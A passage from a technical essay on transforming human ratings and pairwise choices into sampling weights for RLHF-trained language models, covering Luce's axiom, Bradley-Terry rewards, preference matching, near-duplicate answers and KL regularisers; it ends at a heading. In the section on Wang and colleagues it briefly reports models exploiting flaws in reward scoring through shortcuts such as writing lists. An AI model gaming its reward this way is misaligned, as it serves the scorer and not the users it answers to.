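Rank-based weights also make the odds between two answers depend on what else the reference policy produces. Suppose it produces only two answers, equally often, with ratings of 2 and 5. Their percentiles are 0.5 and 1, so a policy that samples in proportion to percentile makes the better one twice as likely as the other. If the reference policy instead produces ten answers equally often, these two and eight with ratings between 2 and 5, the percentiles of the original two become 0.1 and 1. The better one is then ten times as likely as the other, although neither rating has changed. This violates Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options don't depend on the other options available.

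Matrenok and colleagues point out that percentiles become less informative once the model is much better than its reference policy, because almost every new answer then scores near the top. They suggest updating the reference policy from time to time. This separates the good answers again, but it also changes every answer's percentile, even when its rating stays the same.

Percentiles also stretch small differences and shrink large ones. Suppose a reward model scores ten equally likely answers. One is dangerous and scores 1, and the other nine are good and score from 4.91 to 4.99 in steps of 0.01. Sampling in proportion to percentile gives the dangerous answer a probability of 1.8%, half that of the weakest good answer. The best answer gets 18.2%, five times as much as the weakest good one, though their scores differ by only 0.08 points, which may be noise. A softmax policy at τ = 1 gives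 the dangerous answer 0.2% and each good answer about 11%.

A defender of the ordinal view can reply that the example assumes the point in dispute, that the gap between 1 and 4.91 is larger than the gap between 4.91 and 4.99. If the scale is ordinal, the numbers don't establish this. But the example also describes the answer as dangerous, which does establish it, and ranks leave that information out. A designer could keep the information by excluding dangerous answers before computing percentiles.

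Such a label would also help when prompts differ. Every answer to one prompt may be harmless, while the lower half of the answers to another may be dangerous. If neither prompt has tied answers, the percentiles run from 0 to 1 for both, and best-of-two returns an answer from the lower half a quarter of the time. Ratings could have shown the difference if raters used the bottom box in the same way for every prompt.

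## The view that sampling weights should come from choices

Someone who distrusts the numbers on a rating form can count choices instead. If 100 people compare answers A and B and 70 of them choose A, the counts of 70 and 30 have no arbitrary zero or unit. On this view, those counts should be the sampling weights. If the same people had given A a mean rating of 4 and B a mean rating of 3, a reward-proportional policy would sample A about 57% of the time and B about 43%.

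But a prompt has far more than two possible answers, and people compare only a few of them. To get a weight for every answer, a designer has to assume something about how choices from different sets of answers are related.

### Luce's choice axiom

Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options don't depend on the other options, comes from the book *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) gives the axiom in its original form, which describes choosing in stages. The probability of choosing x from a large set equals the probability that the choice is in a smaller set containing x, times the probability of choosing x from that smaller set. The two forms are equivalent if no option ever has zero probability.

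Weights follow in a few steps. Let v(x) be the probability of choosing x when every option is available, and let P(x; S) be the probability of choosing it from a smaller set S. By the axiom,

P(x; S)/P(y; S) = v(x)/v(y).

Now add this up over all the options x in S. The probabilities on the left sum to one, which leaves 1/P(y; S) = Σ v(x)/v(y), so

P(y; S) = v(y)/Σ v(x), summed over the options x in S.

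If another set of numbers v′ predicts the same choices, then v′(x)/v′(y) must equal v(x)/v(y) for every pair, so v′ is v times a constant. The weights therefore form a ratio scale. Multiplying them all by a positive constant is also the only change that leaves the reward-proportional policy the same. Choices can therefore supply the meaningful ratios that ratings lack, as long as the axiom is true.

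Sociologists tried this with occupational prestige. Skvoretz, Windell and Fararo (1974), in *Luce's Axiom and Occupational Prestige*, argued that earlier prestige scales were essentially arbitrary. They used Luce's theory to put prestige on a ratio scale, and tested his axiom by asking people to compare or rank occupations.

Such tests are possible because the axiom predicts some choice rates from others. If 70% of people choose A over B and 60% choose B over C, the product rule multiplies the odds to get 7/3 × 3/2 = 7/2, so about 78% should choose A over C. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* notes that Luce's original result requires data on every possible set of options, which most experiments can't collect. Comparisons of pairs can test the product rule, but not whether the same weights predict choices from larger sets.

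### The Bradley–Terry model and its unit

The Bradley–Terry model applies Luce's rule to pairs, with each weight written as v = exp(r):

P(x chosen over y) = exp(r(x))/(exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))).

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually use this formula to fit a reward r to people's comparisons, then train the language model to earn high rewards. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still presents the method this way.

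Multiplying every v by a constant adds a constant to every r, so the zero of r is arbitrary. The unit isn't, because

r(x) − r(y) = log(P(x chosen over y)/P(y chosen over x)).

If 70% of people choose A over B, A's reward exceeds B's by log(7/3), or about 0.85. Doubling every reward would square the odds to 49 to 9 and predict that 84% choose A. Adding a constant to every reward changes no prediction, because preferences depend only on reward differences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this reward "scale-free" for that reason, but only its zero is arbitrary. Rewards learned from choices therefore carry more information than an interval scale, whose unit is arbitrary too.

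Since exp(r) is v, a softmax policy over r at τ = 1 is the same as a reward-proportional policy over v. The formula v = exp(r) is only a change of notation when r comes from the choices themselves, but it becomes a real claim when r is measured another way, such as by ratings. Breitmoser (2018), in *The axiomatic foundation of logit*, derived the formula for known utilities from Luce's condition and three others: adding a constant to every utility changes nothing, relabelling the options changes nothing, and changing a third option's utility doesn't affect the odds between two others. The last two seem to fail in typical experiments.

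### The choice of noise model

Thurstone, a psychologist, had described choice differently in 1927. In his model, each option has a fixed value, random noise shifts that value each time a person considers the option, and the person picks whichever option seems best at that moment. He tentatively assumed that the noise was normal (bell-curve).

Luce's rule corresponds to another kind, called double exponential or Gumbel noise. Imagine a race in which option i finishes at a random time, and the chance that it is still running at time t is exp(−v_i·t). It finishes first with probability

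∫₀^∞ v_i exp(−v_i·t) · Π exp(−v_j·t) dt = v_i/Σ v_j,

where the product covers the other options and the sum covers all of them. Taking minus the logarithm of each finishing time makes the winner the option with the largest number. That number is log v_i plus double exponential noise. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that no other independent noise of Thurstone's kind gives Luce's rule for choices among three options.

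With pairs alone, the models are hard to tell apart. Suppose that 90% of people choose A over B, 90% choose B over C and 90% choose C over D. Each model then predicts the odds for pairs that nobody has compared:

| Noise | A over B | A over C | A over D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double exponential (Luce) | 9 to 1 | 81 to 1 | 729 to 1 |
| Normal (Thurstone) | 9 to 1 | 192 to 1 | about 16,600 to 1 |
| Exponential | 9 to 1 | 49 to 1 | 249 to 1 |

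For A against C, these odds mean that 98.8%, 99.5% or 98.0% of people choose A. Telling the first two figures apart would take about a thousand direct comparisons. For pairs, exponential noise gives the same predictions as a model Dawkins proposed in 1969. Yellott notes that all three models fitted Dawkins's large set of comparisons very well.

The differences matter to a sampler because poor answers usually outnumber good ones. Suppose there are a thousand answers like D for each one like A. A sampler that used the odds in the last column as weights would return an answer like A 42% of the time with Luce's model, 94% with Thurstone's and 20% with exponential noise.

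Normal noise doesn't yield fixed weights. If 70% of people choose A over B, and a third answer C has the same value as B, then A wins a three-way choice about 56% of the time and B about 22%. Adding C raises the odds of A over B from 2.3 to 2.5.

The amount of noise also determines the unit of r. If raters took enough care to halve the noise, every reward difference would double and a 70 to 30 split would become 84 to 16. A policy that copied their choices would become sharper, even though nobody had changed their mind about the answers.

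### Preference matching

Under Luce's theorem, any power of v is as meaningful a sampling weight as v itself, because multiplying v by a constant doesn't change the policy in either case. Using v itself therefore requires the further claim that a model should give each answer as often as people would choose it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this preference matching and defend it as a way to keep minority tastes from disappearing.

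Standard training misses this target because KL regularisation multiplies the weights by the reference policy. Suppose 70% of people prefer a suggestion of tea to one of coffee, but the reference policy suggests tea only 20% of the time. At τ = 1 the trained model gives tea a weight of 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 and coffee a weight of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so it suggests tea 37% of the time. If the reference policy never suggests tea, the trained model never will either. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme "preference collapse". When they sampled pairs of answers, they found that their reference models often gave nearly all of a pair's probability to one answer. Penalties based on other f-divergences, the family that includes KL, have the same problem.

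They therefore looked for a different term R(π) to add to the reward, one that makes the matching policy the best one. The aim is to maximise Σ π(y)(r(y) + R(π(y))). At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so

r + R(π) + πR′(π)

must be the same for every answer. Under the matching policy, r is log π plus a constant, which gives

R(π) + πR′(π) = c − log π.

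The left side is the derivative of πR(π). Integrating and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The constants don't affect which policy is best, since C₁ adds the same amount to every policy and averaging C₂/π over the policy gives C₂ for each answer. The remaining term, the average of −log π, is the policy's entropy. So the matching policy maximises the average reward plus the entropy. The entropy must have a weight of 1 because the choice frequencies fix the unit of r.

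The plain version failed on real text. After training with it, OPT-1.3B, a small language model, produced unnatural sentences with a perplexity of about 2,340, compared with about 7 after standard training. Perplexity measures how improbable a text's words are, so natural text has a low value. Most possible strings of words are meaningless, and the entropy term rewards a model for spreading its probability over them. Xiao and colleagues then applied the entropy term only to texts that are reasonably probable under the reference policy, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

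To test this version, they sampled two answers to each prompt and measured the KL divergence from the trained model's split between the two answers to the reward model's split. The average divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. These were among the larger gains. On Llama-2-7B at τ = 0.1, for example, the divergence fell from 1.53 to 1.33 at best.

Even a divergence of 1.57 is a poor match. If the reward model split evenly between two answers, a policy that always gave the same one would have a divergence of only log 2, or 0.69. Also, the target was the reward model's split, which may differ from people's actual choices. The entropy term should make answers more varied, but the entropy of Llama's output fell from 1.05 to 0.79 in the run that reached 1.57.

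### Near-duplicates

In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's axiom on the grounds that adding a near-copy of one option shouldn't take customers from the other options. In the best-known version, which the lecture slides *Random Utility Models* credit to McFadden, half of commuters choose a car and half a red bus. If a blue bus joins the route, the axiom requires the car's share to fall to a third, because the odds between car and red bus must stay even. But the two buses would presumably split the bus passengers, and the car would keep its half.

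The objection is serious for language models, because almost any answer can be reworded. Suppose people again prefer tea to coffee by 70 to 30, and there is one way to suggest tea but five ways to suggest coffee. A matching policy gives the tea suggestion a weight of 7 and each coffee suggestion a weight of 3, for a coffee total of 15, so it suggests tea only 32% of the time.

The reference policy can correct this. If it suggests tea half the time and divides the other half equally among the five coffee wordings, the weights are 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 for tea and 5 × 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 for coffee, which restores the 70 to 30 split. A reference policy can distort choice shares in other cases, but here it preserves them, and preference matching loses this benefit by replacing the KL penalty with entropy. The ideal reference policy would give each meaning an equal share and divide that share among its wordings.

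Duplicates cause no problem if every option has the same number of them. Yellott imagines a choice between coffee, tea and milk in which each drink comes in k identical cups. The chance of choosing coffee should not depend on k, and among models of Thurstone's type, only those with double exponential noise guarantee this.

Near-duplicates can also corrupt the reward. For *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, with short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. When annotators chose among one short answer and three informative ones, the fitted reward favoured the short answers, even if a large majority of annotators preferred the informative kind. Suppose 70% prefer informative answers and pick at random among the three. Each informative answer then gets about 23% of the choices, while the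 short answer gets 30%. Xu and colleagues add that the flaw is not pronounced when annotators compare only two answers at a time, as is usual.

Comparing answers in pairs doesn't completely remove the effect of copies. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that standard reward fitting on comparisons is still sensitive to approximate copies, and proposes giving less weight to answers that resemble many others. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) applies a similar correction to models that choose from a list of options. It measures resemblance using the model's internal representations, and the correction is exact only if the copies' representations are identical.

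Some AI models depart from Luce's rule. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports a test on Jev, a model that chooses among listed options. When the experimenters added a paraphrase of a wrong option, the correct option's probability fell from 0.656 to 0.640. Under Luce's rule, it would have fallen to about 0.49. The paraphrase received about a third of the two wordings' combined probability, although an equivalent option should have received half.

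### A population of differing people

The axiom can fail for a group even if each member obeys it and no two answers are alike. Suppose half of the raters give answers A, B and C weights of 9, 3 and 1, and the other half give them 1, 3 and 9. Every pair splits 50 to 50, which suggests that the answers have equal weights and would each get a third of the choices. But if people choose among all three, A and C get 38% each and B gets 23%. Because the pairs satisfy the product rule, two-way comparisons can't reveal the problem, however many there are, unless the analyst knows who made them.

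*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that the Bradley–Terry model has a vanishingly small chance of fitting a population with random rankings. Real opinions aren't random, but we still need evidence that the model fits them closely.

If the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit, the rewards depend on which answers the developer included. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers B, R, G and the other 40% rank them R, G, B. Most people prefer B to R, but R wins 40% of its comparisons with B and all of those with G, an average of 70%, while B wins 60% against each. With equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, the fitted model ranks answers by this average and gives R the higher reward. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a similar reversal in simulation, where adding a third option changed the trained policy from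 almost never choosing R to almost always choosing it.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim for proportionality without the Bradley–Terry model. Ideally, each answer's probability would equal the share of people who like it best. Pairwise comparisons can't reveal this share. For example, if half the population ranks the answers A, B, C and half ranks them C, B, A, every pair is tied and B is nobody's favourite. If all six rankings are equally common, every pair is also tied, but a third of people like B best.

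Comparisons do limit the share of people who can have an answer as their favourite. If only 30% of people prefer an answer to its strongest rival, at most 30% can have it as their favourite. Kim and colleagues sample answers in proportion to these limits. Because the limits are shares of people, they have a true zero and a fixed unit. With two answers and a 70 to 30 split, the policy reproduces the split. It gives each of the three tied answers a third, which is too much for B if B is nobody's favourite.

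In a test of the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, standard RLHF without a KL penalty beat a random choice of film 78% of the time, but never recommended some films that were people's favourites. The proportional policy beat a random choice only 60% of the time, but gave every film at least 49% of its fair share on average. A designer can move between these results by multiplying each limit u by exp(u/τ), and a small enough τ makes the policy recommend a single film again.

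Other work replaces the reward with a game in which two policies compete to give the answer people prefer. The goal is a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time. This approach can handle cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, but it doesn't reproduce choice shares. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth, learnable scoring of the game based on pairwise preferences can guarantee the matching policy as its unique solution, even if the Bradley–Terry model is true.

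### Disagreement and error

A 70 to 30 split among raters may mean that people want different things, or that 30% of them made a mistake. Few people would want a model to give the wrong dose of a medicine 30% of the time because 30% of raters chose it. Xiao and colleagues accept this and require the model to match the split only for prompts that have no single correct answer.

The two explanations lead to different arithmetic. Suppose exactly one of two answers is right, each seems equally likely at first, and each rater independently picks the right one with probability 0.7. If seven of ten raters choose A, the odds that A is right are

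(0.7⁷ × 0.3³)/(0.3⁷ × 0.7³) = (7/3)⁴,

or about 30 to 1. With 70 votes out of 100 they are (7/3)⁴⁰, which is near certainty. If the split reflects taste, more raters only measure the same 7 to 3 more precisely. A policy that keeps sampling in proportion to votes on a factual question therefore wastes most of what the votes reveal.

Asking the same people twice would help to show whether a split comes from stable differences in taste or from random mistakes. If it comes from taste, nearly everyone should repeat their choice. If every rater has the same 30% chance of slipping each time, only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% should. But people who firmly believe something false will also repeat their choice, so on factual questions somebody still has to check the answers.

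## The view that the purpose of the policy should fix the transformation

On the views so far, what people's ratings or choices measure determines which sampling weights are allowed. A designer can instead decide what the policy is for and transform the ratings in whatever way serves that purpose. Psychologists and statisticians have long disagreed about whether it is legitimate to treat numbers this freely.

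### The football numbers

In 1951 Stevens extended his scale types to statistics. Ordinal data allowed medians and percentiles, but means and standard deviations needed an interval scale, and geometric means needed a ratio scale. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) describes his principle as using only statistics that stay the same under every legitimate way of assigning the numbers. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009) explain why this matters in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*. Boys might do significantly better than girls on a maths test, but the difference might no longer be significant when the scores are squared. If the test establishes only the order of the pupils, the squared scores are as legitimate as the originals.

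*Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (Williams, 2021) says that most psychology students still learn Stevens's scale types. Statisticians have been less receptive. *Measurement Scales and Statistics* (1980) calls the link between scales and statistics a misconception, and its author knew of no mathematical statistician who accepted it.

Lord (1953), in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, attacked the rule with a story. A retired professor sells cloth numbers for football shirts from a vending machine. The freshman team buys 1,600 of them and complains that they are too low. A statistician finds that all the numbers that went into the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16, while the freshmen's have a mean of 50.3. He calculates

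(54.3 − 50.3)/16 × √1600 = 10,

and concludes that a random draw would produce such a large gap less than 1% of the time. The professor protests that nobody can add football numbers, which only tell players apart. The statistician answers that "the numbers don't remember where they came from".

Zand Scholten and Borsboom reply that the conclusion is about the machine, not the players. The numbers are nominal when they label players, but Zand Scholten and Borsboom argue that the same numbers form an interval scale when they measure how far the machine favours low numbers, and Stevens allowed means for interval scales. The calculation is consistent with this, because replacing every number n with a·n + b, where a is positive, multiplies both the gap of 4 and the standard deviation of 16 by a, so the result is still 10.

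Velleman and Wilkinson conclude that scale type depends on the question being asked. At a raffle they describe, guests got numbered tickets in order of arrival, and ticket 126 won. One guest treated the winning number as a label when she checked whether her ticket matched, then as a count when she remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room. They also quote Guttman's remark that "permission is not required in data analysis." He wanted researchers to state what they are trying to minimise instead of asking which operations their data allow.

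In 1959 Luce sided with Stevens. In a passage that Velleman and Wilkinson quote, he warned that a conclusion can depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers if an admissible transformation changes how the statistic behind it should be interpreted. How much this matters depends on the question. Someone can first apply any monotone (order-preserving) transformation, such as taking logarithms, when asking whether two models' ratings differ at all, but not when asking whether the average gap is more than one point.

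The same distinction applies to sampling policies. "Show an answer twice as often if its rating is twice as high" is an instruction about the scale, so it requires ratios between ratings to be meaningful. If the policy is instead "Show answers that users would accept", the ratings are only evidence about what users would accept, and the designer can use whichever transformation predicts it best. If someone renumbers the rating form, the designer can refit the prediction to the new numbers and get the same policy.

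### Sampling the good answers

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start from a purpose of this kind. They want the model to answer as the reference policy would, given that the answer is good. By Bayes's rule,

P(y | good) = p0(y) · P(good | y)/P(good).

Since P(good) is the same for every answer, this is a reward-proportional policy whose reward is an answer's probability of being good. That reward has a real zero, for an answer that is certain not to be good, and a fixed unit, because an answer that is certain to be good has a reward of 1.

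In principle, a designer could carry out this policy without scores by drawing an answer from p0, asking a randomly chosen judge whether it is good, showing it if the judge approves, and drawing again if not. Wang and colleagues also allow stronger selection by raising P(good | y) to the power 1/τ. If 1/τ is a whole number k, this amounts to asking k independent judges and showing the answer only if they all approve.

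Standard training with a KL penalty aims for a policy proportional to p0·exp(u/τ), where u is the reward. To match the target, exp(u/τ) must equal P(good | y)^(1/τ), which gives

u(y) = log P(good | y).

A log-probability has no arbitrary unit, so τ is a pure number here, and τ = 1 gives exactly the policy from Bayes's rule.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) similarly derives a reward from a desired policy, giving positive rewards to answers that the reference policy produces too rarely and negative rewards to those it produces too often. In general, the reward τ·log(π(y)/p0(y)) makes any policy π the best policy, provided π gives positive probability to the same answers as p0. The training objective therefore can't show which policy a designer should want.

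### Comparing with a reference answer

Raters often compare two answers instead of calling one good or bad, and developers fit a Bradley–Terry score r to the comparisons. The zero of r is arbitrary for each prompt, so the score alone doesn't show how likely an answer is to be good. Wang and colleagues therefore choose a reference answer for each prompt and count an answer as good if people would prefer it to that one. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

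P(good | y) = σ(r(y) − r_ref), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

and r_ref is the reference answer's score. The function σ is called the sigmoid, so the training reward is the log-sigmoid of the centred score:

u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref).

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt also adds it to r_ref, so u doesn't change.

With v = exp(r), as in Luce's theory, the probability that an answer is good becomes v/(v + v_ref). This probability is nearly proportional to v for answers far worse than the reference answer and close to 1 for far better ones. The next table gives the resulting policy, in per cent, for three answers that are equally likely under p0, with τ = 1.

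| Reference answer | v = 1 | v = 3 | v = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (v_ref = 0.1) | 31.7 | 33.8 | 34.5 |
| Middling (v_ref = 3) | 16.7 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| Excellent (v_ref = 100) | 8.1 | 24.0 | 67.9 |

If the reference answer is poor, almost every answer counts as good, so the policy stays close to p0. If it is excellent, the policy is close to sampling in proportion to v, which would give 7.7%, 23.1% and 69.2%.

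The transformation matters most among very good answers. Suppose people prefer one answer to the reference answer 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With raw scores at τ = 1, the second is about ten times as likely as the first, because its odds of being preferred are 999 to 1 instead of 99 to 1. With transformed scores, it is 1.01 times as likely. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned scoring model could reliably distinguish two such answers.

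For harmlessness, their reference answers were variations of "I can't answer that". No stock reply would work for helpfulness, so they sampled 64 answers to each prompt and used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the answers' scores. The meaning of "good" then depends on the starting model, since a better one would set a higher standard.

### Combining several criteria

Suppose a designer wants answers that are both helpful and harmless. If, for a given prompt and answer, the two judgements are independent, the probability that both are favourable is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

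u(y) = log σ(r₁(y) − r₁,ref) + log σ(r₂(y) − r₂,ref).

Adding raw scores can give a different result. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both criteria, while another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same total, because the odds multiply to 9 × 9 = 81 for the first answer and 9/11 × 99 = 81 for the second. The transformed scores give 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the first and 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45 for the second, so the first answer is 1.8 times as likely.

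The assumption of independence can affect the result. If half of the raters approve of an answer on each criterion, the share who approve on both could be anything from 0 to 50%, and it is 25% under independence. The assumption matters less in the example, where at least 80% of raters must approve of the first answer on both criteria and at most 45% can approve of the second on both. Designers could avoid the assumption by asking raters for a single verdict on both criteria.

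Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small PaLM 2 model, with about 86,000 human comparisons for helpfulness or harmlessness. For each criterion separately, training on transformed scores beat training on raw scores at every distance from the starting model, as judged by both a larger scoring model and a larger version of PaLM 2. Training on transformed scores produced fewer answers with very low scores. It also produced fewer with very high scores, which can be a sign that a model is exploiting flaws in the scoring. The model also relied less on two shortcuts that the scoring models rewarded, writing lists and telling users to consult a professional.

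To combine the two criteria, they compared the sum of transformed scores with the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores. An answer succeeded if it beat the starting model's median score on both criteria. The transformed scores did better in training and when used only to pick the best of up to 191 sampled answers. People didn't judge the final answers, so the results don't establish that users would call more of them good.

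They also tested the two steps separately on helpfulness. Centring the scores alone made no difference, as expected for a softmax policy. Applying the log-sigmoid without centring made the results worse. It uses a score of zero as the standard for every prompt, though the scores' zero point is arbitrary.

### The share of raters above a threshold

A similar method for ratings weights each answer by the share of raters who give it at least a 4. If 90% do so for answer A and 60% for answer B, and p0 gives the two equal probability, the odds of sampling A rather than B are 3 to 2. Under a strictly increasing recoding f, a rating is at least 4 exactly when the new number is at least f(4), so the shares don't change. Sampling in proportion to them is therefore meaningful even if the ratings are ordinal. The earlier proof that no weight function works for ordinal ratings doesn't apply here, because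 it assumed a fixed function of the number alone, whereas this threshold changes with the recoding.

Velleman and Wilkinson mention percentages as data that don't fit Stevens's types, because percentages have limits at both ends and can't be shifted. This is an advantage for a sampling weight, since nobody has to choose a zero or a unit.

The designer still has to choose the threshold, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose nine of ten raters give A a 4 and the other gives it a 3, while six give B a 5 and four give it a 1. If the threshold is a rating of at least 4, nine raters meet it for A and six for B, but if it is 5, none meet it for A and six still do for B.

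| Minimum rating | Share for A | Share for B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 60% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 60% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 0% | 60% | 0% |

These shares are also related to the average rating. A rating of 4 meets four of the thresholds 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and in general a rating of s meets s of them. Averaging over raters gives

mean rating = (share giving at least 1) + (share giving at least 2) + … + (share giving at least 5).

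For A the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0 = 3.9. Sampling in proportion to the mean rating is therefore the same as drawing an answer from p0, picking one of the five thresholds at random, and showing the answer if a random rater's grade meets that threshold. Every answer meets the lowest threshold, so numbering the form from 1 to 5 mixes in the reference policy. Numbering it from 0 to 4 removes that threshold.

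This gives equal steps a meaning that a designer could check. Users differ in how good an answer must be for them to accept it. If equal numbers of users require at least the second, third, fourth and fifth boxes, the mean on the 0–4 form is proportional to the chance that an answer satisfies a random user, provided raters' grades are a fair guide to users' opinions. If instead half of the users require at least the fourth box and half require the fifth, the weights should be 45% for A and 60% for B.

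A single approval is a weak filter, however. With the threshold at 4, the policy shows A 60% of the time, so a new rater would give the answer at least a 4 with probability

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78.

The reference policy already achieves 0.75, and always showing A would achieve 0.9. A designer who only wants to satisfy as many people as possible should always show A. Sampling in proportion to the shares suits someone who wants to keep much of the reference policy's variety while making unpopular answers rarer. A designer who required ten independent approvals, which corresponds to τ = 0.1, would show A 98% of the time.

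### The regulariser as a hidden transformation

A designer can also transform the ratings unintentionally through the choice of regulariser, the penalty that keeps a policy close to the reference policy. The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence, D(π‖p0), and the forward KL divergence is D(p0‖π). *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) proves that replacing reverse KL with forward KL has the same effect on the best policy as a monotone transformation of the reward.

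With forward KL, the objective is Σ π(y)s(y) − τD(p0‖π). At its maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so s(y) + τp0(y)/π(y) must equal the same number λ for every answer. Solving for π gives

π(y) = p0(y) · τ/(λ − s(y)),

where λ is above the highest rating and makes the probabilities sum to one. Under reverse KL, a transformed rating s̃ would have the weight exp(s̃/τ). The two policies match if

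s̃ = −τ log(λ − s) + constant.

The slope of this function, τ/(λ − s), is positive and increases with s, so forward KL preserves the order of the ratings but stretches the gaps near the top relative to those near the bottom.

Zhang and Ba derive similar transformations for other penalties. One is the chi-squared penalty, τ Σ (π(y) − p0(y))²/p0(y), which is twice the squared penalty described earlier for the same τ. The weights it produces are linear in the rating, and it gives the reward-proportional policy when τ is half the mean rating. For the ratings 2, 4 and 5, with p0 uniform, the penalties compare as follows.

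| Penalty | Probabilities (%) | Log-odds of 4 over 2 | Log-odds of 5 over 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, τ = 1 | 3.5, 25.9, 70.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Forward KL, τ = 1 | 9.6, 22.4, 68.1 | 0.85 | 1.11 |
| Chi-squared, τ equal to half the mean rating | 18.2, 36.4, 45.5 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

With forward KL, the step from 4 to 5 counts for more than the two steps from 2 to 4 together. A team that believes the steps on its rating form are equal would probably not expect this. If the team has to use forward KL, it can restore the softmax policy by first compressing the high ratings with the opposite transformation.

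The scale type of the ratings doesn't determine which penalty to use, because for a fixed τ, adding a constant to every rating leaves the best policy unchanged under any of these penalties. But forward KL makes the odds between two answers depend on the other answers, through λ. If the only answers are rated 2 and 4, forward KL makes the one rated 4 4.2 times as likely as the one rated 2, and adding an answer rated 5 reduces this ratio to 2.3. Under reverse KL the ratio is 7.4 in both cases. Changing λ has the same effect as shifting all the ratings, and only exponential weights keep the same ratios under every shift. Among penalties of this family (the f-divergences), only reverse KL guarantees that the odds between two answers don't depend on the others.

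*CARE-RFT* (2026) derives the best policy for another penalty, which compares the policy with a blend of itself and the reference policy. This best policy also reweights the reference policy without changing the order of the rewards.

Experiments with forward and reverse KL have produced conflicting results. Zhang and Ba trained a small Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. It averaged 42.3% on seven sets of questions with forward KL and 36.4% with reverse KL, though adding a term that spreads probability more widely raised the reverse KL result to 42.5%. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that reverse KL worked better for mathematical reasoning, probably because forward KL kept the model's choices too random.

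Tasks where a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0 are a poor test of how a penalty changes the spacing of ratings. They have only one gap between ratings, so the transformation can only make the best policy sharper or flatter. A test of spacing needs at least three grades, as on a rating form.

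## What adjusting the temperature can and cannot undo

Doubling every rating makes a softmax policy sharper, but doubling the temperature τ as well restores the original policy. People who treat ratings as an interval scale rely on this adjustment, since a designer has to choose τ anyway. People who trust only the order of ratings reply that no τ can correct a rating form with uneven steps between ratings. The algebra supports both claims and shows what kind of data could reveal uneven steps.

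### What a free parameter absorbs

Suppose someone applies a recoding f and then picks a new temperature τ′. The softmax policy stays the same if

exp(f(s)/τ′) = k · exp(s/τ)

for every rating s. Taking logarithms gives

f(s) = (τ′/τ) · s + τ′ log k.

The multiplier τ′/τ can be any positive number, and the added constant can be any number. Changing the temperature to aτ therefore keeps the softmax policy the same under any affine recoding a·s + b with a > 0. With τ fixed, the policy stays the same only under shifts (a = 1).

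For the power rule with a new exponent α′, the condition is f(s)^α′ = k · s^α, so

f(s) = k^(1/α′) · s^(α/α′).

If the exponent α is free, changing it to α/b therefore undoes any recoding of the ratings from s to a·s^b, the rescalings that a log-interval scale permits. For example, if the ratings are squared, halving the exponent restores the policy. Changing the exponent cannot undo a shift. Renumbering a form from 1–5 to 0–4 gives the lowest rating a weight of zero, and zero raised to any positive power is still zero. The reward-proportional policy cannot use this adjustment at all, because its exponent is 1 by definition.

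Papers on GFlowNets often use "temperature" for the exponent too. Kim, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Scale Logits for Temperature-Conditional GFlowNets*, train one network to sample in proportion to R^β for many values of β, and call β an inverse temperature. The name is consistent because R^β = exp(β log R), so the power rule is the softmax rule applied to the logarithm of the reward, with τ = 1/β. But a new temperature can correct for a change of unit only if the ratings themselves go into the exponential, and for squaring the ratings only if their logarithms do.

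Neither parameter can change which of two answers is more likely. *Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets* (Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner, 2026) gives an example from drug design, where a molecule gets a separate score for each shape that a protein can take. One molecule scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, and another 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58. The first has the higher weighted average, 0.72 to 0.60, but the second ranks higher, 0.58 to 0.10, under a rule that uses only the worst quarter of the weighted scores. No exponent turns one ranking into the other, so a team that averages its raters' scores when it should have used the lowest one can't correct the ranking by adjusting either parameter.

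### Two ratings and three

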